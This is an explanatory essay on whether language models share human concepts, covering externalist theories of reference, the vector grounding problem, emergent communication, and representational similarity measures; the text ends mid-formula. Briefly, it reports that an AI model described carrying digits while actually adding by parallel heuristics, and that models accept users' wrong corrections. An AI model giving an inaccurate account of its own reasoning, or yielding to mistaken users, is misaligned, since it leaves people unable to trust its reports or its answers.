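Since the 1970s, many philosophers of language have held semantic externalism, the view that what a word is about depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as where the word came from and who else uses it. If this view is right, someone can share a concept with us while understanding it badly, and the differences between a person's brain and a language model's parameters might not stop them from sharing concepts. Externalism would also support the reply to Nissani that a model's words are about our world because we wrote its training texts.

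### Water, arthritis and Peano

In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but the first is talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ. When chemists later analyse the liquid, they discover what the word already referred to rather than giving it a new meaning. The case supports the premise that what is in a speaker's head does not fully determine what their words refer to. Reference must also depend on the speaker's surroundings and the history of the word.

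Putnam's other example is that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must already mean beeches when they say it. They rely on other people who can tell the trees apart, and Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a man who has had arthritis in his joints for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge takes this to show that the man had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some private ailment. If the same man had grown up where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of complaints, including his, his belief would have been true and about something other than arthritis,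 even with nothing different inside him. So a community can help determine what its members think, as well as what their words mean.

According to Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), someone first gives a thing a name, and other people pick the name up from one another in a causal chain that leads back to that baptism. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. This suggests that a speaker can refer to someone without having any true belief that picks that person out.

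### Whether a model can join the chain

Mandelkern and Linzen think critics of language models have overlooked the possibility that a model's words refer to things because of the people whose text it trained on. Those people were already using the words to refer, but the octopus argument treats the model's input as bare strings of symbols. Suppose Luke reads a sentence containing the name "Peano", and a model trains on the same sentence and then produces it. If Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because of where he got the word, the model's might too. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have no such link to Peano.

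They present this as a possibility, and say it depends on whether the model belongs to our linguistic community in the relevant sense. To suggest that joining is easy, they describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns language entirely from text on a screen. Most people would probably agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, so readers may be crediting him with wishes and intentions that a model lacks.

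Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They think philosophers built the standard theories around human speakers, and that a less human-centred version would not need intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe Cappelen and Dever's proposal in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, we can picture a system as keeping a file of information for each name. The name refers to the object that was the dominant causal source of the information put in the file during training. A file on Peano could be full of mistakes and still be about Peano, as long as most of its information came from him.

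Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise two problems for Cappelen and Dever's view. First, millions of people are called Muhammad. If a model has one vector for the name, and most of the text behind it is about a famous boxer, then the model refers to the boxer even when it writes to another Muhammad about his credit score. This problem looks fixable, because a model builds a different representation of the name in each context, and a file could correspond to one of those representations. The second problem is harder, because most effects don't represent their causes, so Cappelen and Dever need to say what is special about the causes of a model's vectors.

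### Whether borrowing a word takes an intention

Kripke didn't think a causal chain was enough. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from us but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. So Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he is right, a language model that can't intend anything can't pick up a name's reference from us in this way.

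Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that Mandelkern and Linzen can't do without Kripke's requirement that speakers have the right intentions, because the history of a word is not enough to determine its reference. Wherever there is H₂O there is also oxygen, so the history of "water" leads back to oxygen just as surely as to H₂O. Appealing to chemists doesn't settle the matter, because they use the word differently for a warm water bath and for an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. This is Quine's problem of rabbits and rabbit parts, applied to histories. It shows that history alone can't explain how "water" came to mean water. But if human speakers had already fixed the word's meaning, a model would only have to pass it on, so the dispute is about what passing it on requires. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have the right intentions,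 or if Kripke was wrong to require them, though he doubts that models have such intentions.

The intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that implicitly representing oneself as going along with how others use the word would be enough. They leave open whether models do this.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack the intentions that determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Yet what she said seems false, which suggests that her intention fixed the meaning despite her listeners' more sensible interpretation. They count an intention as implicit if a speaker's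 concept (here, of the animal) leads her to use the word. They argue that a model can't have even an implicit intention, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

A language model uses the same vector for both kinds of bat only in the first layer, before the surrounding words change that vector. The model can represent the two differently by the time it produces its next word. So by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, whether a model has something like an implicit intention is partly an empirical question. They also argue, as Nissani does, that the same word patterns would produce the same model even if the words had different meanings. An externalist can accept this, since the two speakers in Putnam's story have the same beliefs and still refer to different liquids.

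Steffen Koch accepts that models have no intentions but thinks they can refer without them. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, he argues that Kripke's condition is meant to exclude cases like the aardvark. People can drop a naming practice or start another, so something has to ensure that they continue the old one. Developers build a model to use words as they are used in its training texts, and Koch thinks this design ensures continuity just as the intention does for people. Mitchell Green objected that models learn words from statistics over vectors, which doesn't seem to be how people learn them. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim was about what the model does with a word, whatever the mechanism. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chains but also appeals to design to argue that a model's names can refer derivatively.

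Koch's argument seems sound for familiar names, but it works less well for a name that a model makes up, because there is no earlier use to continue. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this the novel reference problem. They think that model output may get its meaning from human text, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original.

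*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) accepts that Burge's patient can think about arthritis without properly understanding it, but only because he belongs to our linguistic community, and it argues that language models belong to no such community. One sign that the patient belongs is that he defers to his doctor. Models also accept corrections from users, but they sometimes do so when the user is wrong, which is unlike deferring to an expert.

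### The vector grounding problem

So far the question has been about a model's words, but in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask about its internal representations. They start from Harnad's puzzle about someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of symbols. The vector grounding problem is the question of how those vectors could be about anything in the world without a person to interpret them.

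Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The representation and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The representation and images, sounds or movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | The representation and those of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
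| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of the word in a conversation |
| Epistemic | The representation and a store of facts about dogs |

They take referential grounding to be the central kind because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. If a system connects the word "dog" to an internal image of a dog, we still have to explain what makes the image about dogs, just as we did for the word. They make an exception for logical words like "and".

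They draw on mainstream theories of how brain states represent things to set two conditions for referential grounding. First, the internal state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, it must have the function of carrying that information, a function it gets from its history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because that is why they have persisted. Similarly, certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they make an error when an optical illusion causes them to respond to an edge that isn't there. The second condition deals with the objection that everything has causes, because most effects don't have the function of carrying information about their causes.

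A language model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet we don't doubt that they can think about it. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and success at that depends only on text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that developers usually train models further after pretraining. Suppose that judges repeatedly compare two answers and pick the more accurate one, and training adjusts the model to favour answers like it. Training then preserves internal states because they help the model get facts right, which gives those states the function of tracking facts. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything, given that models are already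 impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance is a separate matter from having states that are about something, and that many simple animals have such states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found that its activations encoded the state of the board. When they altered the activations so that a disc changed from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. But Othello has fixed rules and pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited domains.

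Their view has a strange consequence. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained model, the copy would give the same answers, but its states would at first be about nothing because they have no history. Neither testing the models' behavior nor inspecting their parameters could distinguish the copy from the original, so establishing this kind of sharing would require looking at how a model was made.

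*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu 2023) objects that a language model has the wrong kind of history. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so flies help to select its detector. A language model is trained on the judgments of human raters, who compare its text with what they believe. If all the raters believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training would favour internal states that lead to that answer. The objection is strongest where raters can't check the facts, and weaker where their beliefs are reliable. It also has less force against some newer systems. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links what they perceive to whether their actions succeed.

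Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People can check a text against their own experience, but a model has only content that people have already grounded. It does well when it reaches conclusions that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. That description is fair, but it may not count against shared reference, because most of us also borrowed the word "uranium" from other people. A model trained only on text differs from us in having borrowed all of its words this way, rather than just some.

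### The same subject, different judgements

If a model has inherited our word "arthritis", its false statements about arthritis are mistakes about the same disease that doctors treat, and we can show that they are wrong by citing a medical journal. Without a shared subject, the model's statements would not contradict a doctor's, so there would be nothing to correct.

Burge's patient and his doctor are both talking about arthritis, even though the patient wrongly thinks he has it in his thigh. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still means elms by "elm", but can't be relied on to identify one. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may inherit reference from us, but points out that a causal chain doesn't explain how a model organises what it has learned about a name, or how it tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Inherited reference therefore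 supplies only half of sameness of content, the most demanding grade of sharing. The two concepts may still have different bases, and the speakers may sort new cases differently.

Deference can make up for some gaps in a speaker's understanding. A person who isn't sure about a tree can ask a forester, and a model can look it up. Deference helps less with a word like "cruel", because nobody can settle what counts as cruel the way a forester can identify a tree. When a case comes up that the community has never considered, each speaker has to decide for themselves whether the word applies. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model might decide differently from people. It may have learned to track whatever features of the world helped it predict text or earn rewards, and those features need not group things as human concepts do, even though people wrote the text.

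## How the same answers can come from different concepts

An invented case, small enough to work through by hand, shows how two systems can agree for a long time without sharing a concept.

### Two agents and two words

Suppose a language has two words for pebbles, "dax" and "fep". Each pebble has a shape from 0 (round) to 1 (long) and a texture from 0 (smooth) to 1 (rough). The prototype dax is at (0.2, 0.2) and the prototype fep is at (0.8, 0.8). Two agents know both prototypes and name each pebble after the nearer one, as in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. They use weighted distance, as the tasters of lemon and honey did, and the table gives its square, $D$. The shape agent gives shape a weight of 0.9 and texture 0.1, and the texture agent does the reverse. Unequal weights are realistic, since young children often go by shape when they apply a new noun to other objects. For a pebble at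 (0.2, 0.8), the shape agent's $D$ to the prototype dax is $0.9 \times 0^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.036$.

| Pebble | Shape agent: $D$ to dax, to fep | Texture agent: $D$ to dax, to fep | What they call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | 0.009, 0.261 | 0.001, 0.349 | Both say "dax" |
| (0.7, 0.9) | 0.274, 0.010 | 0.466, 0.010 | Both say "fep" |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.036, 0.324 | 0.324, 0.036 | Shape agent "dax", texture agent "fep" |

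If pebbles came in every combination of shape and texture equally often, the agents would disagree about four in every nine. They usually agree only if most of the pebbles around them are round and smooth or long and rough. If they disagree about 1 per cent of pebbles, the chance that 100 independently drawn pebbles include none of these is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. It takes about 300 pebbles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. But a tester who suspects that the weights differ can check with one well-chosen pebble.

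### Agents that invent their own words

In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Steels and Belpaeme simulated agents that had to form their own colour categories. All of them had the same model of human colour vision and the same learning rule. In each round, an agent saw four colour chips from a shared set of 1,269 and had to find a category that fitted one particular chip and none of the other three. After 1,000 rounds, ten agents succeeded almost every time, even though they had divided up the colours differently.

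Steels and Belpaeme then let the agents talk. A speaker named one of four chips, making up a word if necessary, and a hearer pointed to the chip it took the word to mean. The agents strengthened words and categories that led to success, and the hearer adjusted its categories after a failure. By the end they succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also measured how far apart two agents' categories were, with 0 meaning identical. Agents that had learned alone scored between 9 and 10, while agents that also talked to each other scored between 0.3 and 0.55. Agents from two populations that had never been in contact scored roughly 4 to 6.

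This partly supports inferring shared concepts from successful communication, because talking made the agents' categories more alike. When agents formed their categories before trying to talk, the categories differed too much for communication to work. But a word only has to pick out the right one of four chips, so some differences never cause a failure. Steels and Belpaeme describe a word that could mean either "bright" or "yellow". If the brightest thing in view is usually also the only yellow one, both meanings can persist in the population for a long time, until the agents see something bright and blue.

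They also used a clustering program to extract colour categories from photographs. The categories varied about half as much between agents when the colours came from natural or city scenes as when they were random. Yet the categories from natural scenes had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones, against 0.56 for those from random colours. So learning from the same world as people did little to make the categories more like human ones.

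*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) finds many ways of naming colours that are highly efficient, meaning they convey a lot for their complexity, but do not closely resemble any human system. Neural networks moved towards human-like systems more clearly when they both communicated and passed their language on to new learners over many generations than when they did only one of these. The need to communicate well therefore allows many systems, and passing a language on to new learners narrows the range. Other research on communicating agents has treated successful coordination as a sign of shared interpretations. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) examines this assumption with agents that communicate from separate environments.

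Agents can match each other almost perfectly without talking about what a human observer would think they are. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studies a game in which two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, see the same two photographs, perhaps of a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which one is the target and sends one of 100 symbols, which the receiver must use to pick the target. Both receive the photographs through an image-recognition network that already represents what pictures show, so we might expect some symbol to come to mean "beaver".

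The agents learned to play well in 96 of 100 runs. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared their internal representations using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the similarities between items in one system with those in another. The correlation was 0.98 between the two agents, but only 0.33 between each agent and the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender. For a telephone and a cabin in a field, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the agents still picked the right image 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agents trained on a harder game, in which the two saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, still scored 87 per cent on noise.

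The agents evidently shared a code for low-level differences between two inputs. When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that the symbols expressed comparisons, something like "the darker one", rather than kinds of thing. The mismatch is therefore between the agents and a human observer, who sees one agent tell another which picture shows the beaver and assumes that they have a word for beavers.

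Later researchers confirmed this and looked for remedies. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can easily win such games by computing a code from an image's low-level content, perhaps even its pixels, whatever the image shows. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), the researchers penalised agents when their representations drifted from the similarities in the input. The representations then stayed close to the input, and the agents communicated just as well. Since agents can succeed with either kind of representation, their success is not evidence of which kind they have.

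### Same outputs, different representations

There is a mathematical reason why a network's outputs don't settle what happens inside it. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work it out for a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. The network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden representation $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output $y$. Now take any invertible matrix $Q$, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, exactly undoes. Replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. Then

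$$y = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)\,x = W_2\,(Q^{-1}Q)\,W_1\,x = W_2W_1\,x$$

The output is the same for every possible input, but the hidden representation is now $Qh$ instead of $h$.

If $Q$ only rotates the hidden points, the distances between them stay the same, but most other choices of $Q$ change them. Suppose the hidden layer holds the tasters' sweetness and sourness scores from the earlier example, with lemon at (3, 9), orange at (6, 5) and honey at (10, 2). The orange is 5 from both of the others. If $Q$ doubles the first number, the orange is 7.2 from the lemon and 8.5 from the honey. If $Q$ doubles the second number instead, those two distances are swapped. In each case $Q^{-1}$ halves the doubled number before it affects the output, so all three networks give identical answers. Yet the orange is equally close to the lemon and the honey in the original network, closer to the lemon in the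 second, and closer to the honey in the third.

Networks can give the same answers with very different internal activity. Braun and colleagues studied a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the network's hidden activity for the items, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

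Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, and Braun and colleagues identify one pressure against them. When small random disturbances affect the weights, the linear networks that perform best on average all have the same pattern of similarities, which the training data determine. Noise in the input doesn't have this effect, and neither does requiring the network to do well on new examples. Synapses in the brain fluctuate, and some common training methods favour small weights, which pushes towards the same pattern. Brains and networks may therefore end up with similar representations. But Braun and colleagues stress that this similarity would result from particular pressures on a system, so we can't infer it from good performance alone.

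Some theorems do let us infer something about representations from outputs, for a family of models that includes language models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives one that applies when two models assign exactly the same probabilities for every input and meet a "diversity condition", which roughly requires the inputs and outputs to be varied enough. The representations just before the output step are then the same up to an invertible linear map $Q$. Such a map can change distances, as it did with the orange, but a point that lies between two others will still lie between them, so convex regions stay convex. For earlier layers, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) derives an approximate match that also preserves distances, provided that the later layers don't stretch or squeeze the space too much.

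Two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) extends the guarantee to models with similar logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. These results don't apply directly to people, because the theorems compare models of the same mathematical form, and we have no reason to think a brain has that form.

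### Two skulls

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every input it can get. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. The researchers gave the other network random starting weights and the same layout, then trained it to reproduce the picture in the standard way, by making small corrections to its weights.

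The two networks produce their images very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and the later layers build on it, with separate neurons for the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, separate, piecemeal computations produce the two halves, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. When the researchers varied single weights, the bred network's skull might wink or its mouth might change height, while the trained network's skull became distorted in meaningless ways. The contrast remained when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This is evidence against the possibility that the trained network is just as orderly but shows it only in combinations of neurons, as could happen if a matrix like $Q$ had scrambled a tidy representation.

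Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles one regularity with several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should vary independently interfere with each other. They think the order of learning is partly responsible. Picbreeder's users came across symmetry long before any image looked like a skull, so every later image inherited it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly.

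Kumar and colleagues have only suggestive evidence that large models have fractured representations. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The researchers say that it may have learned a single way of counting, or that more training examples may have corrected its answers while leaving its representations fractured. Correct answers are compatible with both, so deciding between them requires looking inside the model. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes an addition to the training objective meant to steer networks towards the regular patterns found in Picbreeder.

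### Adding one way and describing another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

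Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation of a sum differs from its actual method because it learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to work them out internally without such a guide. So a textbook explanation of a concept is weak evidence that the system applies the concept that way. People also often misdescribe how they reached an answer, so a mismatch between explanation and method doesn't by itself make the model's grasp of addition different from ours.

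Kumar and colleagues cite this case as a sign of fracture, because the model uses a collection of rules of thumb where one procedure would do. But Lindsey and colleagues also found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 becomes active in tables of costs, in astronomical records, and in academic references where the model has to work out a journal's year from its volume number. In one such reference, they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently reuses this piece of arithmetic in very different settings, which a fractured representation would not allow. These are selected successes, though, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

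### The functionalist reply

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a belief or a concept is the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it leads to, rather than what it is made of. Two pocket calculators can both add even if their circuits have nothing in common. A functionalist could therefore say that two systems that behaved alike on every possible input might have the same concepts, despite any internal differences. Some functionalists would disagree, because they count the relations between inner states as part of the role. Anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth story would also disagree, since the twins behave alike but refer to different liquids. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to systems that match on *every* possible input, and ordinary conversation covers very few of those inputs.

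The reply doesn't remove the difference between the two pebble-sorters, because they would sort a round, rough pebble differently, even if nobody ever finds one. Steels and Belpaeme's agents also still differ, because they would name some chips differently. The agents in the image game match each other closely, but they differ from people in behaviour as well as internally, since no person could use the word "beaver" to tell one patch of random noise from another.

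The reply is much more convincing for the networks that differ only by $Q$. Whether the orange is nearer to the lemon or the honey in the hidden layer has no effect on any output, so it would be odd to say that these networks have different concepts of an orange. The digit network with the elephants is less clear, because the researchers held its labels fixed only for the training images, so it might label other images differently.

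Whether the model shares our concept of addition depends on how reliable its method is. If it gave the right total for every possible sum, it would differ from a schoolchild as someone who uses an abacus differs from someone who uses a pencil, and we would normally say that both can add. If it failed on some sums that carrying would get right, its concept would differ from ours, just as quus differs from plus.

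The skulls are the hardest case because the two networks return the same colour at every position, so they behave identically if positions are the only inputs. But *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene on them. We might also count new lessons as inputs. Doing so is natural for people, since anything we hear can change how we think later, and we expect a child who has the concept of a face to apply it to new faces.

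Kumar and colleagues showed that the networks respond differently to changes in their weights, and inferred that they would also learn differently. They did not test this by teaching the networks new pictures. Even a difference in learning might not show that the networks have different concepts. Inserting $Q$ into a linear network usually changes how fast it learns, and we wouldn't say that a slow learner has a different concept just because it is slow. The difference would matter if the two networks drew different new faces after the same lessons, but then a test of their behaviour could detect it.

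## How a match between two conceptual spaces is measured

Two systems can give the same answers but organize concepts differently internally, so researchers also compare how each system organizes them. They give both systems the same items and work out how far apart each system places every pair. These distances can come from people's ratings, brain scans, or the numbers a network uses to represent each item. A high similarity score between the two sets of distances is evidence of a structural match, but common measures define a match differently, and some give high scores to systems that agree about very little.

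An invented example with four foods can illustrate most of these measures. A person rates how different each pair of foods is on a scale from 0 to 10, and a language model's embeddings give a distance for each pair.

| Pair | Person's rating | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, lime | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Lemon, orange | 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Lime, orange | 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
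| Orange, honey | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Lemon, honey | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Lime, honey | 9 | 6 | 0.65 | 6 |

The main disagreement is about lemon and honey. The model puts them fairly close together, perhaps because so many cold remedies mention both.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA takes two tables of distances between the same items and correlates them. Ratings and network distances are on different scales, so researchers usually correlate the ranks. If there are $m$ pairs without ties, and $r$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the correlation is

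$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum r^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here the differences are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. With six pairs, $\rho = 1 - 36/210$, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means that the person and the model put the pairs in the same order, and unrelated systems score about 0 on average.

We can judge whether 0.83 is high by comparing it with the scores that wrong labels produce. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the model's four points. The correct assignment gives 0.83, and none of the others gives more than 0.66. With an unrelated model, the correct assignment would still score highest about 1 time in 24, so four foods provide only modest evidence.

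A model can get a high RSA score even if it captures only broad categories. Suppose a person compares ten fruits and ten vehicles, and finds each item more similar to everything in its own category than to anything in the other. A model that could tell fruits from vehicles, but treated all fruits as equally similar to each other and all vehicles as equally similar to each other, would score about 0.86.

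A low score can also be misleading. RSA on the hidden layers could show a mismatch between the networks that differed only by the matrix $Q$, even though that mismatch never affects what the networks do.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the lists of numbers instead of a table of distances. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each item and a column for each number the first system uses, and let $Y$ be the same for the second system. The columns need not correspond, and there can be more of them in one table than in the other. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, we compute

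$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The top of the fraction is large when columns of $X$ rise and fall together with columns of $Y$, and the bottom keeps the result between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the two clouds of points have the same shape, apart from rotation, reflection and overall size. The "kernel" is the table of similarities between items, and a version of CKA can use other definitions of similarity.

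Because CKA squares the deviations from the average, one unusual item can dominate the result. If each system uses only one number per item, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. If one system gives four fruits the values −1, 1, −1 and 1, and the other gives them 1, 1, −1 and −1, CKA is 0. Adding a tractor, which both systems put at 20, raises CKA to 0.98, though the systems agree about the fruits no better than before. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* lists outliers among several known causes of misleading CKA scores. Another is that in many embedding spaces the points all lie in roughly the same direction.

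### Mutual nearest neighbours

A third measure ignores distant pairs altogether. For each item $i$, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each system, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and work out what fraction of them appear on both lists. The score is the average over all $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

With the four foods and $k=1$, lemon and lime are each other's nearest neighbours in both the person's space and the model's, and orange's nearest neighbour is lemon in both. Honey's nearest neighbour is orange in the person's space and lemon in the model's. The score is therefore 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Unrelated systems would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.33 here.

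Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose this measure because they thought it might not matter exactly how similar an orange and Bill Gates are in a system's representation. But the score, and so whether two systems count as agreeing about neighbours, depends heavily on $k$, the number of neighbours compared. The model that only distinguishes fruit from vehicles would score 1 with $k=9$, since the nine nearest neighbours of any fruit are the other nine fruits. With $k=3$, its three nearest neighbours for any fruit would be a random three of those nine, and it would score about 0.33.

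### Matching without labels

RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap all require someone to say in advance that the model's point for "lemon" goes with the person's lemon. Unsupervised alignment has to discover the pairing. A common method minimises the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, named after the mathematicians Mikhail Gromov and Leonid Vaserstein. Its only inputs are two tables of distances, $D$ and $D'$, and it searches for the matching $T$ that makes them as similar as possible:

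$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}$$

$T_{ik}$ is the share of item $i$ in the first system that the method assigns to item $k$ in the second. Every item within a system has the same total share. A small sum means a good match. The sum is small if, whenever $T$ matches $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$, the distance from $i$ to $j$ is close to the distance from $k$ to $l$.

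For four foods, we can try all 24 one-to-one matchings. If we divide the person's ratings by 10 and add up the squared differences over the six pairs, the correct matching has the lowest total, 0.275. The next best matchings total 0.315, and one of them swaps lemon with orange. So we can recover the right names from the distances alone, but only by a narrow margin.

Even two unrelated systems always have a best matching, so a researcher who knows the correct labels should also report how many of them the method recovered. Symmetry can make several matchings equally good, as with the four compass points. With more items, trying every matching becomes impossible, and a search may stop at one that is better than similar matchings but not the best overall.

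Bender and Koller's octopus would need a method of this kind. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who used a closely related method that allows only one-to-one matches. With ten categories, they could check every possible way of matching the categories between a vision model and a language model, and the best match paired up to all ten correctly. Ten well-separated categories are easy in one respect, because the method needs only broad differences to match them. The paper also describes a study by Roads and Love, which found that the pairing becomes easier to recover as the number of concepts grows, because each concept then has more distances to identify it by.

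### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used these tools to argue that networks trained for different purposes, on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the claim after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On their view, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner can work out what that world is like from either.

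Huh and colleagues' first evidence comes from 78 vision models, which they grouped by how many of 19 image tasks each did well. The more capable models were more alike. Second, they compared vision models with language models. They gave each of 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then measured how much the image's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with the caption's. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. However, the highest scores were only about 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and identical neighbours would give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. They also report that an early attempt with CKA showed only a very weak trend.

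They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Its central quantity is pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two events $a$ and $b$ occur close together than they would by chance:

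$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

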